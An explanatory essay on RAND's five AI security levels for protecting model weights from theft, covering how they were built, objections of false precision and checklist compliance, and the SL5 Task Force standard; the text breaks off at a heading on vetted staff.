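# AI Security Levels as Shared Vocabulary and Planning Benchmarks Rather Than Certifications

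## What AI security levels are and why they are disputed

AI security levels are a five-step scale of how well a developer protects an AI model from theft. The scale ranges from SL1, which should stop an amateur, to SL5, which might stop the most determined operation of a major state. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, introduced the scale. Engineers, companies and journalists have since used the levels for their own purposes, and much of the dispute is over which of those purposes the scale is suited to.

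### What a thief gains

The AI model behind a chatbot is a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and the finished weights hold its abilities. RAND (2024) cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. It also cited a rumour that GPT-4's training data came to ten terabytes or more. Running a finished model was cheap by comparison, at under half a cent for about 750 words. A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, put that saving at hundreds of millions of dollars at least in an interview with 80,000 Hours (*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*).

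The money is only part of it. A developer who offers a model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for abuse and cut off a user, and none of these controls binds someone with a private copy. The thief still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the arrangement of its calculations), though RAND thinks the weights themselves may give the architecture away. In a follow-up on protecting research know-how, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, draw the contrast with a stolen training method, which is worth little to a group without chips, data and engineers. Stolen weights work at once. Nor can anyone recall them: RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that ranked among the most capable of its time. (Where a developer publishes the weights on purpose there is nothing left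 to guard, and the levels do not apply.)

The weights fill terabytes, so copying them out takes a volume of traffic that a defender may be able to detect or block. But the developer cannot keep the weights offline, because paying customers expect the model to be available all day.

### Five levels, five grades of attacker

RAND sorts attacking operations into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to their people, time, money, tools and prior access. It then defines one level of protection against each grade.

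| Attackers | Rough size of the operation | Level | What protection at that level should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000, no tools or access prepared beforehand | SL1 | Likely stop amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000, own attack tools | SL2 | Likely stop most professional attacks of moderate effort or with no particular target |
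| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also employees, with less money and skill but real access | SL3 | Likely stop crime syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: standard operations of leading cyber powers | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state resources such as legal cover and wiretaps | SL4 | Likely stop most such operations |
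| OC5: top-priority operations of the strongest states | A thousand specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, infrastructure built over decades | SL5 | Stop most such operations, as far as one could plausibly claim |

According to the last column, a system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas at SL5 one "could plausibly" claim that it can. None of the definitions gives a percentage for "likely".

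The word "most" in the SL4 definition applies to operations taken one at a time, so a system could meet the definition, on a natural reading, and still probably lose its weights to repeated attacks. RAND estimates that the leading states can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. If a system has a 95 per cent chance of defeating each operation and faces twenty independent ones, the chance that it defeats all twenty is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 per cent.

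### The definition and the benchmark

Each level has two parts, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together. The level definition is the outcome in the table's last column: which attackers the system stops. The level benchmark is a list of measures that, in the judgement of the experts RAND consulted, a system at that level needs at a minimum. (In AI, "benchmark" usually means a test of a model's abilities. Here it always means the list.)

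The lists are cumulative. For SL2, a developer keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, logs sensitive interactions and brings in outside reviewers. For SL3, the developer also lets staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard, runs a programme against insider threats and builds two independent layers of security. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave and raises the number of layers to four. SL5 raises it to eight and places the stored weights on a completely isolated network.

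A developer can meet the benchmark for a level without meeting the level's definition. It might carry out every measure on the SL3 list but overlook a spare copy of the weights on a poorly guarded machine, which is RAND's own example of how an otherwise thorough defence fails. RAND also allows that a developer might leave out several measures and get the same protection by other means. A completed list is therefore rather weak evidence that a system has reached a level. Falling well short across the whole list is better evidence that it has not, which is close to how RAND recommends reading the list.

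The two parts also age differently. OC2 is a professional with $10,000 to spend, and the damage that $10,000 can do changes over time. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national security programme, warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If that is right, a system that met the SL2 definition in 2024 may fail it now, even with every measure still in place. RAND expected to have to correct the benchmarks over time.

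### Four uses of a level

People use the levels in at least four ways, which differ greatly in how accurate the level must be, what evidence must support it and who must check it.

The least demanding use of security levels is as shorthand in conversation. In her talk *Security*, on protecting data centres and model weights, Lisa Thiergart estimates that most AI companies are finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, adding that none of this is publicly stated. Her audience learns roughly that the companies can cope with opportunists but are not yet ready for organised crime, let alone states. An error of half a level would do little harm. Speaker and listener need a similar idea of what the terms mean, but nobody has to produce evidence or appoint an assessor.

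A level can also be a planning target, set in advance so that people can organise work, money and dates around reaching it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats SL5 this way, although RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. Planners rely on the benchmark more than on the definition. A list of measures is useful to them if it is right about the slow and expensive ones, even if it is wrong about several quick ones. The evidence for such a list is mostly engineering judgement about what each measure involves and how long it takes. The planner's own staff can check it, since nobody outside is relying on it yet.

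That changes when a company publicly commits to a level. Google DeepMind, for instance, has published a safety framework that ties stages of AI capability to recommended RAND levels. Outsiders who rely on such a document need to be able to tell whether the company has kept its commitment. That requires a level with a reasonably definite meaning, evidence the company is willing to share, and someone outside the company to review it. California's law SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

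Certification is the most demanding use of a security level. An assessor makes a formal finding that a system meets fixed criteria, and a contract or licence may depend on the result. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares seven American security regimes, in fields from nuclear plants to payment cards, and finds that such a regime needs a body with authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way of verifying compliance, and enforcement. Two competent assessors looking at the same system should reach the same finding. This is hard to achieve with a level definition, because an assessor cannot commission real operations by a foreign intelligence service and count how many fail. Hired attackers can imitate some of these operations. For the rest, an assessor is likely to rely on the many items in the benchmark that can be inspected.

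### False precision and checklist compliance

One objection to the levels is false precision, because five numbers look like a measurement but rest only on rough judgement. Attackers differ in funding, skill, numbers, infrastructure and access, and these do not rise together. OC3, for example, covers both a disgruntled researcher with a password and no budget and ten professional criminals with a million dollars. The steps are also uneven, with the budget ceiling rising tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. RAND concedes that it has combined several factors into a single scale, and describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum. OODA Loop's *Don't Rely on Tiered Rankings to Measure Cyber Power* makes a related argument against tables that rank states, on the grounds that cyber weapons are easy enough to build or buy that a state with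 modest resources can compete with the large ones. It is not criticising RAND's scale, but the argument also applies to any scale that sorts attackers by their resources.

The problem is at least as bad on the defender's side. A company might have a network that would frustrate an intelligence agency and offices that any patient burglar could enter. If its level reflects its weakest point, the company ranks near the bottom of the scale, and the number hides both its strong network security and the location of the gap. An average would be worse than useless, because a thief can choose the weakest point. RAND's own findings support this criticism. It identified 38 routes to the weights, in nine categories, and held that extra strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another. Even the phrase "this company is at SL3" is incomplete, because it doesn't specify whether the level applies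 to the company's weights or its research secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply a parallel scale to secrets and observe that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its secrets.

Experts also disagree about what SL4 and SL5 would require. RAND's interviewees ranged from those who thought the SL3 benchmark sufficient against every attacker to those who thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. With opinion spread this widely, a critic can fairly ask what the difference between an SL4 and an SL5 rating means.

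In a study for the organisation SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. The median score was 18 per cent, and they found the commitments too vague for outsiders to judge whether a company had kept them. One of their examples is DeepMind's phrase "generally aligned with RAND SL 2", which they call a vague qualifier. DeepMind explains in a footnote that it means RAND's goals for the level and not the benchmarks, so outsiders have no list to check and must judge an outcome that is very hard to observe. Companies could address this criticism by writing more precisely, but it does show that a numbered level can make a loose promise look firm.

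The opposite worry is that companies would treat the benchmark as a checklist. Managers can count completed measures but not thefts that never happened, so they would shift budgets towards what they can count, and staff would start with whatever is easiest to document. Nobody would get credit for finding a forgotten copy of the weights, because that isn't on the list. After a few years, a company could prove that it had done everything asked of it, but nobody would be responsible for asking whether it could stop a capable attacker. RAND warned that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's specific needs and towards a predefined set of requirements. Its own benchmarks already include some predefined requirements. The SL3 list includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a US government document on protecting sensitive data held by contractors, and the SL4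 list includes compliance with a federal standard for cloud services.

Mitch and colleagues give evidence from older regimes. Firms that handle payment cards must meet an industry standard, which is verified partly by an automated external scan. Independent researchers found that some scanners missed known vulnerabilities, so firms sometimes received certificates despite serious weaknesses. In the American programme for chemical plants, the responsible department had gone more than a decade without reviewing its cybersecurity guidance. These cases show that certification does not guarantee security. It is harder to say how often it fails to do so, and Mitch and colleagues had too little public data on security performance to conclude which kind of regime protects best.

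The objections about false precision and box-ticking are hard to answer together because fixing one tends to worsen the other. Spelling out exactly what each level requires reduces false precision, but companies are then more tempted to treat the longer, stricter list as a checklist. If companies are instead free to reach the outcome in their own way, the level number becomes less informative.

The authors reply that both objections misunderstand the purpose of the levels. They offered the levels as a common language and a rough guide for planning and investment, and wrote that the benchmarks "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". On that view, a level can be approximate without being misleading, and there is no test to game.

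RAND does not control how others use its AI security levels. In December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026), the reviews placed both companies at or just below level three of five. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) presented the same news as a failure to reach the "required" Level 3 standard, although RAND had stated that the levels do not in themselves imply what security anyone must have.

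## The RAND report: how the levels were made and what their authors say they are for

The RAND report that introduced the levels also explains what they are for, and it describes how they were made in enough detail that a reader can check the explanation against the method.

### Why the authors wanted levels

An AI company's security team normally decides which attackers to plan for and how much protection is enough. RAND thinks this is appropriate, since the team knows a lot that it cannot responsibly share with outsiders. It becomes a problem when a theft would harm people outside the company. The public then depends on one team's view of the danger, which may be idiosyncratic, and policymakers need a way to discuss that view with the company. Several companies had already published policies promising stronger safeguards for more capable models. An official reading such a promise needs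 to know which measures the company means and which attackers they would stop. In its summary, RAND (2024) describes this as the need for a "shared language between AI developers and policymakers".

General security guides, such as the Cybersecurity Framework from the US standards institute NIST, had been dropping predefined levels and letting each organisation work out its own requirements, which makes it easier to fit security to the organisation. RAND objects that organisations then reach "wildly different conceptions" of what it takes to stop the attackers they worry about. Two companies can follow the same guide faithfully, and one ends up prepared for a foreign intelligence service while the other is prepared only for an amateur hacker. RAND accepts this where a firm risks only its own money, but it wants common reference points for a technology whose theft could endanger others. It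 places its benchmarks closer to narrow, prescriptive standards such as ISA/IEC 62443, which covers industrial control systems.

This is a good argument for having reference points, but it does not by itself show that they should form a single ladder, since two people could discuss "insiders" and "foreign intelligence services" without numbering them. RAND's reason for the ladder is that companies and policymakers were trying to match growing AI abilities to growing security requirements, which takes an ordered series of steps. So the authors saw the levels as more than vocabulary. They expected from the beginning that people would build commitments on the levels, called them a rough blueprint for company policies, and thought the shared understanding would also serve "other forms of governance."

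The RAND authors think the level a developer should reach depends on how capable a model is, whether its abilities threaten national security, and whether the same abilities are already available by other means. They note an active debate about whether some models need securing at all. They intend the benchmarks to inform a security team's decisions, not overrule them. Each level therefore describes roughly the protection a developer will probably need if it wants to stop a particular group of attackers.

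In RAND's follow-up on research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the condition explicit. They ask what protection an organisation would probably need if it wants to defend a given secret against a given class of attacker, or if others expect it to. They call their framework both "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and "conditional". "Conditional" is the better word, because RAND defined SL5 when it thought nobody could build such a system, so there was no existing system to describe. Since the condition can be other people's expectations, a regulator or a customer can supply it, and the level then works as a requirement even though RAND did not impose one.

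### Thirty-two interviews and 190 scores

The levels rest mainly on interviews. RAND spoke to 32 experts (31 according to its final chapter). Six were national security officials and six were prominent people from the security industry. Fourteen were senior staff of leading AI companies, eight of them in security. The rest were four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies and two specialists in insider threats. More than half therefore worked, or had worked, for the kind of company that would have to pay for the measures. RAND probably could not have avoided this, because few other people know how these companies run their models, but it may matter when the experts disagree about what a measure costs.

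To build the scale, RAND defined five grades of attacker, collected ways of stealing model weights, estimated which attackers could use each one, and then sorted defensive measures into levels.

RAND required each of the 38 ways, which it calls attack vectors, to be realistic. For most, it found evidence of use in a real attack on a computer system. It also accepted vectors that most of the commenting experts thought were new but likely, and a few that several experts said had been used in secret.

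RAND then scored every vector from 1 to 5 for every grade of attacker, giving 190 scores. A score represents the chance that a single operation of that grade would succeed. A 1 means up to 20 per cent, a 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. An attack succeeds if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if it doesn't reach them, so a score is not the probability of a theft. RAND assumes that the target is an average technology company with protection at about SL1, plus any special defence the vector is meant to get round. If a grade covers very different attackers, the score is for whichever is best at that attack. Manipulating staff into helping scores 3 for amateurs and 5 from OC3 upwards. Training an agent and getting him hired by the company scores 1 up to OC3, 3 at OC4 and 5 at OC5.

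The scores came from a looser process than a survey. Experts gave first estimates, saw tentative scores, sent in corrections, and in some cases debated the scores at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the authors encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Some answered with ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The authors condensed these responses into what they call a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, and set aside views that documented attacks contradicted.

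This is a sensible way to get 190 judgements from 32 busy people, and bands 20 points wide don't imply great accuracy. But an unchallenged score may reflect either broad agreement or a lack of interest, and readers can't tell which because the table gives one number per cell, with no range.

### How a measure gets its level

A measure against a given attack vector goes into the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that vector. For example, if only OC4 and OC5 attackers have a better than 20 per cent chance of succeeding with a method, the defence against it belongs in SL4.

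Counting through RAND's scores with this rule in hand gives the following distribution.

| Weakest attackers who score above 1 | Number of vectors | Vectors that score exactly 2 at that grade |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | 7 |
| OC2 | 5 | 5 |
| OC3 | 14 | 10 |
| OC4 | 8 | 5 |
| OC5 | 1 | 1 |

For 28 of the 38 vectors, the level depends on a score of 2, the lowest that counts. If that score fell by one step, the rule would move the matching defence up a level or, for a military takeover, off the scale.

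An illustrative example, with invented votes, shows how little it can take to move a measure the other way. A side-channel attack picks up physical traces of a computer's work, such as radio signals that leak from the hardware, and reconstructs data from them. RAND scores it 1 for OC3 and 2 for OC4, and protection of the stored weights against the simplest attacks of this sort is accordingly on the SL4 list. Suppose that five experts scored the attack for OC3, and that the authors simply took the rounded average:

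- Three experts say 1 and two say 2. The average is 7/5, or 1.4, which rounds to 1. OC3 attackers do not count as capable of the attack, and the measure stays in SL4.
- One of the three then reads about a criminal gang that has bought the equipment, and changes his score from 1 to 2. The average is now 8/5, or 1.6, which rounds to 2. The measure moves to SL3.

Only one of the five experts has moved, and by a single step, but a company that had finished the SL3 list the day before now lacks a measure, although it has changed nothing. This hardly matters to someone planning to reach SL4, whose plan includes the measure either way, but it determines whether an assessor passes or fails the company. The example is plausible, since RAND reports that opinions on side-channel attacks varied especially widely. The real process was less mechanical, so the authors could correct an odd result, but an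 outsider cannot repeat their deliberations and arrive at the same list.

In the last row of the table, only one vector, a military takeover, first becomes feasible at OC5. If the rule alone had determined the lists, SL5 would add little to SL4 except plans for an invasion. Its actual contents, such as the completely isolated network and mathematical proof that key hardware behaves as designed, must have come from elsewhere. The authors say they also considered how measures interact and how many layers should back each other up, and that they settled the lists through rounds of consultation and compromise, without a strict formula. They could hardly have relied on the rule alone, because it cannot grade the strength of a defence. It shows that protection against leaking signals should begin at SL4, but not how much more of it a defender needs against OC5. The published scores therefore support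 the lower lists much better than they support SL5.

None of the four steps estimates how well a finished list works, which leaves a gap between the lists and the level definitions. The scores describe attacks on a company with roughly SL1 protection, so they can show which attacks an SL3 system has to defend against, but not how often it would stop them. The claim that a system with the SL3 measures can likely thwart a crime syndicate rests on the general judgement of the people RAND consulted.

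For research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tried to close this gap. Twenty experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten by correspondence, judged how feasible each attack was and how well defences would work against it. The team then used "gap scores" to compare the two judgements and find levels that looked too weak or too strong. This is a better check than the first report had, though both judgements are opinions from the same small group. The experts answered yes or no, and the team converted the totals into scores from 1 to 5, so a middling score may mean that the experts were evenly split rather than that they thought an attack moderately feasible.

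### Where the experts agreed and disagreed

RAND's interviewees largely agreed about the contents of SL1 and SL2. At SL3 they disagreed over details, with some wanting the level slightly stricter or looser and some wanting to add or remove a few measures. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about the whole idea. Some thought SL3 was enough and others thought nothing was enough, so possibly none of the 32 held the "center of mass" view between them.

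The estimates of attacks followed the same pattern. Experts largely agreed about ordinary digital break-ins but disagreed widely about spies, physical intrusion, tampering with suppliers, and anything involving the two strongest grades of attacker. For attacks specific to AI, they mostly agreed that nobody knew. So the scale is best supported for the attackers that security staff deal with daily. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If this secrecy explains the disagreement, interviewing more people would not resolve it, because most of them would be guessing too.

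The levels also depend on which experts are consulted. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted the value of shielded rooms and sound insulation, while those from the intelligence world mostly thought them essential against a state. With a few more former intelligence officers on the panel, the upper levels would probably have been stricter for the same attackers.

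RAND's original interviewees disagreed about two security measures. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Some considered limits on how fast data can leave a system incredibly useful, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. Anyone who takes the sceptical side on both questions will regard a good part of SL4 as expensive measures that add little real security.

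There was overwhelming agreement on two points. One was the value of modern, well-run basic infrastructure, which makes every other measure easier to carry out. The other was confidential computing, which protects data even while a processor is working on it but was not yet ready for routine use in 2024.

RAND mentions in passing that its experts agreed more about which measures belong in each list than about which contribute most to security. This makes the benchmarks hard to use as checklists, because a company with nine tenths of the SL3 list in place cannot tell from the list whether the missing tenth is minor or something the other measures depend on. RAND does name some urgent priorities, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave all ranking of measures within a level to each organisation.

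The false-precision objection therefore has little force against SL1 and SL2, where people who disagree about much else would write similar lists. It has some force against SL3 and a lot against SL4 and SL5. RAND says so in its text, but the labels "SL2" and "SL5" look equally definite.

### The missing probabilities

The scores for attack vectors have percentage bands, but the levels built on them do not, and the "likely" in "can likely thwart" covers a wide range. Suppose a system faces ten independent operations of the grade it should stop. If it defeats each one with probability 0.8, the probability that it keeps its weights through all ten is about 0.11. With 0.9 it is about 0.35, and with 0.99 about 0.90. In ordinary English, all three systems "can likely thwart" the attacker.

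Real operations are not independent. A defence that stops one gang will probably stop the next nine if they try the same thing, which raises the second figure from 0.35 towards 0.9. Attackers also learn from their own and others' failures, which lowers it again. RAND points out that its scores concern a single operation and that many attempts raise the overall chance of a success. It does not apply this to the levels, and doing so would require knowing how many operations a company faces in a year, which nobody outside the intelligence services is likely to know.

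Repeated attacks also affect which measures belong on the lists. Under the rule for sorting measures, a vector with a 15 per cent chance of success scores 1 and counts as infeasible. Yet across ten independent operations with that chance, the probability of at least one success is about 80 per cent. Success here still means a step towards the weights, not the theft itself. A defender who expects many attackers of one grade would benefit from adopting some measures from the level above.

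RAND's definition of SL5 requires only a plausible claim, so people who need a number will supply their own. One natural reading is that a top-priority Chinese operation would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing to get the weights within two years, though the definition contains neither that percentage nor that period. Someone with long experience of formal security regimes might read the same pages and conclude that the listed measures would fall far short of 80 per cent, and that only not building the model would reach it.

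The two readers share a language for the attacker. RAND describes OC5 by staff, money and time, so they can quickly establish that they both mean a thousand specialists with a billion dollars, not a state using all its resources against one company. They can then see that they disagree about whether the defence would hold. The vocabulary is useful for isolating that disagreement, but it doesn't measure how secure the defence is. The label itself is less helpful, because ISA/IEC 62443 also uses "SL" for its security levels, and a specialist from that field may well ask which SL5 is meant.

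A more basic criticism is that documents of this kind mistakenly equate security with enforcing a policy. A policy sets out who may access what, and enforcement ensures that people comply. If the policy overlooks a way in, perfect enforcement leaves it open. Organisations that find a demanding rule too expensive also tend to install something weaker and describe it as equivalent. One entry in the SL5 list makes this easy by calling for strict limits on external connections to a "completely isolated network", even though such a network would have no external connections.

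RAND has a partial answer, because its lists include measures meant to find what the lists have missed. SL3 includes hiring a well-funded outside team to attack the system with access to its design, and SL4 adds attempts to copy the weights out. Such a team can find gaps in the policy as well as lapses in enforcement. However, RAND's overview of the lists includes these tests without specifying a required result, so a company could satisfy the entries even if the attackers succeeded and it fixed nothing.

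### The language of requirements

Parts of the report read like a standard, despite its disclaimers. RAND introduces each benchmark as the estimated "minimum requirements" of a system that meets the level's goals. From SL2 upwards, the first entry in each list is that the organisation "has implemented all controls" from the levels below. RAND writes in the conclusion that the work lets organisations "concretely assess" whether they roughly meet a level's threshold, which is close to what an assessor does.

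On a charitable reading, which is probably the right one, the "benchmark system" RAND describes for each level is an example. It includes all the controls from the levels below, but developers don't have to copy it exactly. This reading is consistent with RAND's allowance that a developer may reach the same protection by other means.

The word "minimum" does not fit this reading, because a system that lacks any item on a true minimum list is not at that level. RAND can reasonably claim that nearly every system at a given level would have nearly all of these measures or something equivalent. That claim is weaker than the wording suggests, but it is useful and very likely true, at least for the lower levels.

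Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are less consistent on this point. Their chapter on method describes the levels as bundles of measures "sufficient to mitigate threats" from the matching attackers, but their chapter on the levels describes the measures as estimated minimum requirements. If the measures were sufficient, a company could prove its security by completing the list, whereas if they were a minimum, a critic could prove its insecurity by finding one missing item. Each could quote the report for support, but the kind of expert opinion the team collected can't establish that the measures are sufficient or that every one is necessary.

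The entries that look most exact are the numbers of independent security layers, which double at each step from SL3 to SL5. RAND explains the increase by saying that state attackers hold large stocks of software flaws unknown to the makers and may have methods years ahead of public knowledge, so a defender must expect individual layers to fail. This is a reason to use more layers against stronger attackers, but it doesn't explain why the numbers should be four or eight.

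Invented figures show how much a count of layers depends on the layers being independent. Suppose an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting through any one layer. If the layers are independent, the chance of getting through two is 9 per cent, through four about 0.8 per cent, and through eight less than 0.01 per cent. Now add a 5 per cent chance that the attacker has something that opens all the layers together, such as control over an administrator who manages all of them. The attacker's chance is then about 5.8 per cent with four layers and about 5.0 per cent with eight, so doubling the layers barely helps. Independence is far harder to inspect than the number of layers, and two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether two layers with the same administrator are independent.

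The charge of false precision is strongest against the benchmarks, because the lists contain counts and the word "all", whereas the level definitions are openly vague. A careful reader can learn from the authors' disclaimers how to interpret the lists, but an official who copies the SL4 list into a contract may not copy the paragraph explaining that it is not a standard.

### What a shortfall can show

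RAND makes one claim for the benchmarks that survives most of these difficulties. It says a benchmark can help identify whether an organisation "consistently falls short" of what experts expect at a level, and so may not be safe from the attackers that level is meant to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same claim about research secrets in almost the same words.

The claim does not hold in reverse, because a thief needs only one route that the defender has left open. In one of RAND's cases, attackers got into LastPass, a company that stores other people's passwords, through an outdated media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years. A company could keep every machine it owns up to date and still be vulnerable to this kind of attack. RAND also assumes that capable attackers have methods no expert has listed, and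 warns that its estimates may understate the threat. In most of its analysis of states, RAND assumes a foreign intelligence service working in secret, so the same list gives less protection against theft by the intelligence service of a company's own country.

A hypothetical example shows the difference in evidence. Out of 100 companies, 30 would stop OC3 attackers and 70 would not. Of the 30 secure companies, 27 have finished the SL3 list, and the other three protect themselves in some unusual way. Of the 70 insecure companies, 28 have also finished the list but have overlooked something.

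| | Would stop OC3 attackers | Would not | Share that would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the list | 27 | 28 | 49% |
| Fell well short | 3 | 42 | 7% |

An outsider who hasn't seen the list would give any one of these companies a 30 per cent chance of being secure. A finished list raises that to about 50 per cent, and a large shortfall lowers it to 7 per cent. A large shortfall therefore comes fairly close to showing that a company is insecure, but a finished list is far from proof that it is secure.

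RAND sets no threshold for a consistent shortfall, so identifying one takes judgement, and a company missing one item may simply have found another way to meet the same need. A shortfall is also weaker evidence of poor security at the higher levels, where the experts disagreed. An expert who believes that the SL3 list stops every attacker will not be alarmed by a company that lacks most of SL4. The experts agreed on SL1 and SL2, so a company missing half of either list cannot point to such disagreement and should explain the gap.

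The figures in the example also depend on why companies finish the list. If no outsider requires it, those that finish are mostly those that care about security. Suppose a contract or a licence depends on completion, and 63 of the 70 insecure companies now finish the list too, doing as little work as will count. Of the 90 companies with finished lists, 27 are secure, which is 30 per cent. Of the ten without, three are secure, which is also 30 per cent, so whether a company has finished the list no longer helps show whether it is secure. The RAND report's insistence that the benchmarks are not a compliance regime therefore matters, because a benchmark can reveal a shortfall only as long as companies have little to gain from appearing to meet it.

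## The SL5 standard: using a level to set lead times and guide investment

A security level is likely to be most useful for planning, because a company planning its own security has no reason to complete a list just to impress others. The most developed attempt so far to use a level this way is the SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published as version 0.1 in March 2026. They took a level that RAND thought nobody could yet reach and identified which parts a company would have to start working on years ahead.

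### The Task Force and its draft

The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the standard, is a non-profit project that began in March 2025 at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Lisa Thiergart leads it with Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. In May 2025 she described a group of about 40 people in her talk *Security*. By the time the standard appeared, the task force had a technical track of 100 people, made up of security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. A separate group of senior security managers steered the work. The acknowledgements list the head of security at OpenAI, the deputy head at Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA). They include a disclaimer that being listed does not imply endorsement, so no company has committed to the standard by taking part.

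Thiergart and colleagues assume the attacker is RAND's OC5, with about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. They mainly have in mind an AI company that is close to automating its own research. At that stage, they argue, a model is worth more for the research it does inside the company than for what customers pay to use it, and rival states have strong reasons to steal or sabotage it. The standard therefore covers research secrets, the data that goes into a model and the output that comes out, as well as the weights, and it is meant to prevent both theft and sabotage.

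The SL5 standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security measures. It reprints 43 entries from the catalogue and adds what SL5 demands beyond them. Thiergart and colleagues chose these entries because they take years to put in place. SL5 also requires many other measures, including most of those in existing high-security regimes, but they left these to later revisions. A company that carried out everything in version 0.1 would still be well short of SL5. That would be strange in a standard for assessors, but it suits planners, who can look up the quick measures later.

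The Task Force released the draft as a preprint in May and reports updating it on June 4 (SL5 Task Force, 2026). The updated draft is still version 0.1.

### Preparing early and deciding late

The Task Force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. A company does the slow work now, without knowing whether it will ever need SL5. The Task Force calls having this work done in advance "optionality". The company postpones quick but disruptive measures, such as cutting a network off from the outside world, until someone decides that the danger justifies them.

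Starting early matters because some security measures can't be put in place quickly. A company can fix a missed software setting in an afternoon, but if it discovers in 2029 that its building leaks radio signals, it will need another building. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology says that on the default path, AI will likely be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5. Thiergart guessed in 2025 that the effort had started about three years late.

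Much therefore depends on how long the slow items really take. Three of them account for most of the standard.

### Secure facilities

American intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive material in rooms called SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), which are built to rules known as ICD 705. Thiergart and colleagues apply a subset of these rules to every place from which a person or machine can reach the protected network, including remote offices. Walls, floor and ceiling form one unbroken barrier with sound insulation and shielding against radio leaks. There are no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stops anyone from following a colleague in, and they may not bring wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

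The weights are kept further inside, on isolated sub-networks called Weight Enclaves. Each enclave must fit within a single facility, and hardware at its boundary limits how fast data can leave. Its computers are in racks with their own shielding, rated at 100 decibels, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion.

Builders can add some of this to an existing site, but the authors want the shielding designed into the structure as far as practicable. Published lead times come mostly from firms that sell the work and are for ordinary SCIFs, often no larger than an office. Adamo Security, a vendor, says even the smallest projects very rarely go from bidding to move-in within six months. Materials such as sound-rated doors and power filters can take months to a year to arrive, according to Bryan Construction's *How to Build a SCIF*, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's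 review of a finished room can take seven months. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), an advisory firm's guide, puts the whole process at up to several years.

A data centre full of AI chips is a much larger construction job than an office, and nobody has built one to SL5, so there is no measured construction time. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) gives only a vague estimate of "years", but according to every source, a company could not fit the construction into a six-month activation period.

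### Chips with built-in protection

AI models run on specialised processors called accelerators, each installed in a host computer with its own ordinary processor. If the host controls the accelerator's memory, an attacker who takes over the host can read the model's weights. Thiergart and colleagues want to take that control away from the host. Data would arrive encrypted, and the accelerator would decrypt it only internally, block the host's access to its memory, and encrypt the results before releasing them. It would also run only code with a valid cryptographic signature, encrypt its traffic with neighbouring chips, and resist attempts to open it with tools.

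Commercial chips do part of this. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, the example in the standard, depend on a protected area of the host's own processor to isolate memory and verify code, and the manufacturers' security claims exclude physical attacks. An attacker who controls the host might also run approved operations, each harmless on its own, in an order that carries data out. A chip could prevent this by checking the order of operations, or a company could permit only large blocks of operations that it has verified in advance. The second method may complicate the work, but it needs no help from the chip maker, so a company could adopt it without waiting for new chips.

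Most of the other features have no such shortcut and must be in the design before the chip goes to manufacture. The authors warn that they take "years to develop", without giving a number. An AI company cannot speed this up because the chip maker sets the schedule. It can only state its requirements while the architects are still designing the chip, and if it misses that stage, it has to wait for another generation of chips. The authors list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will exist in time.

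### Vetted staff

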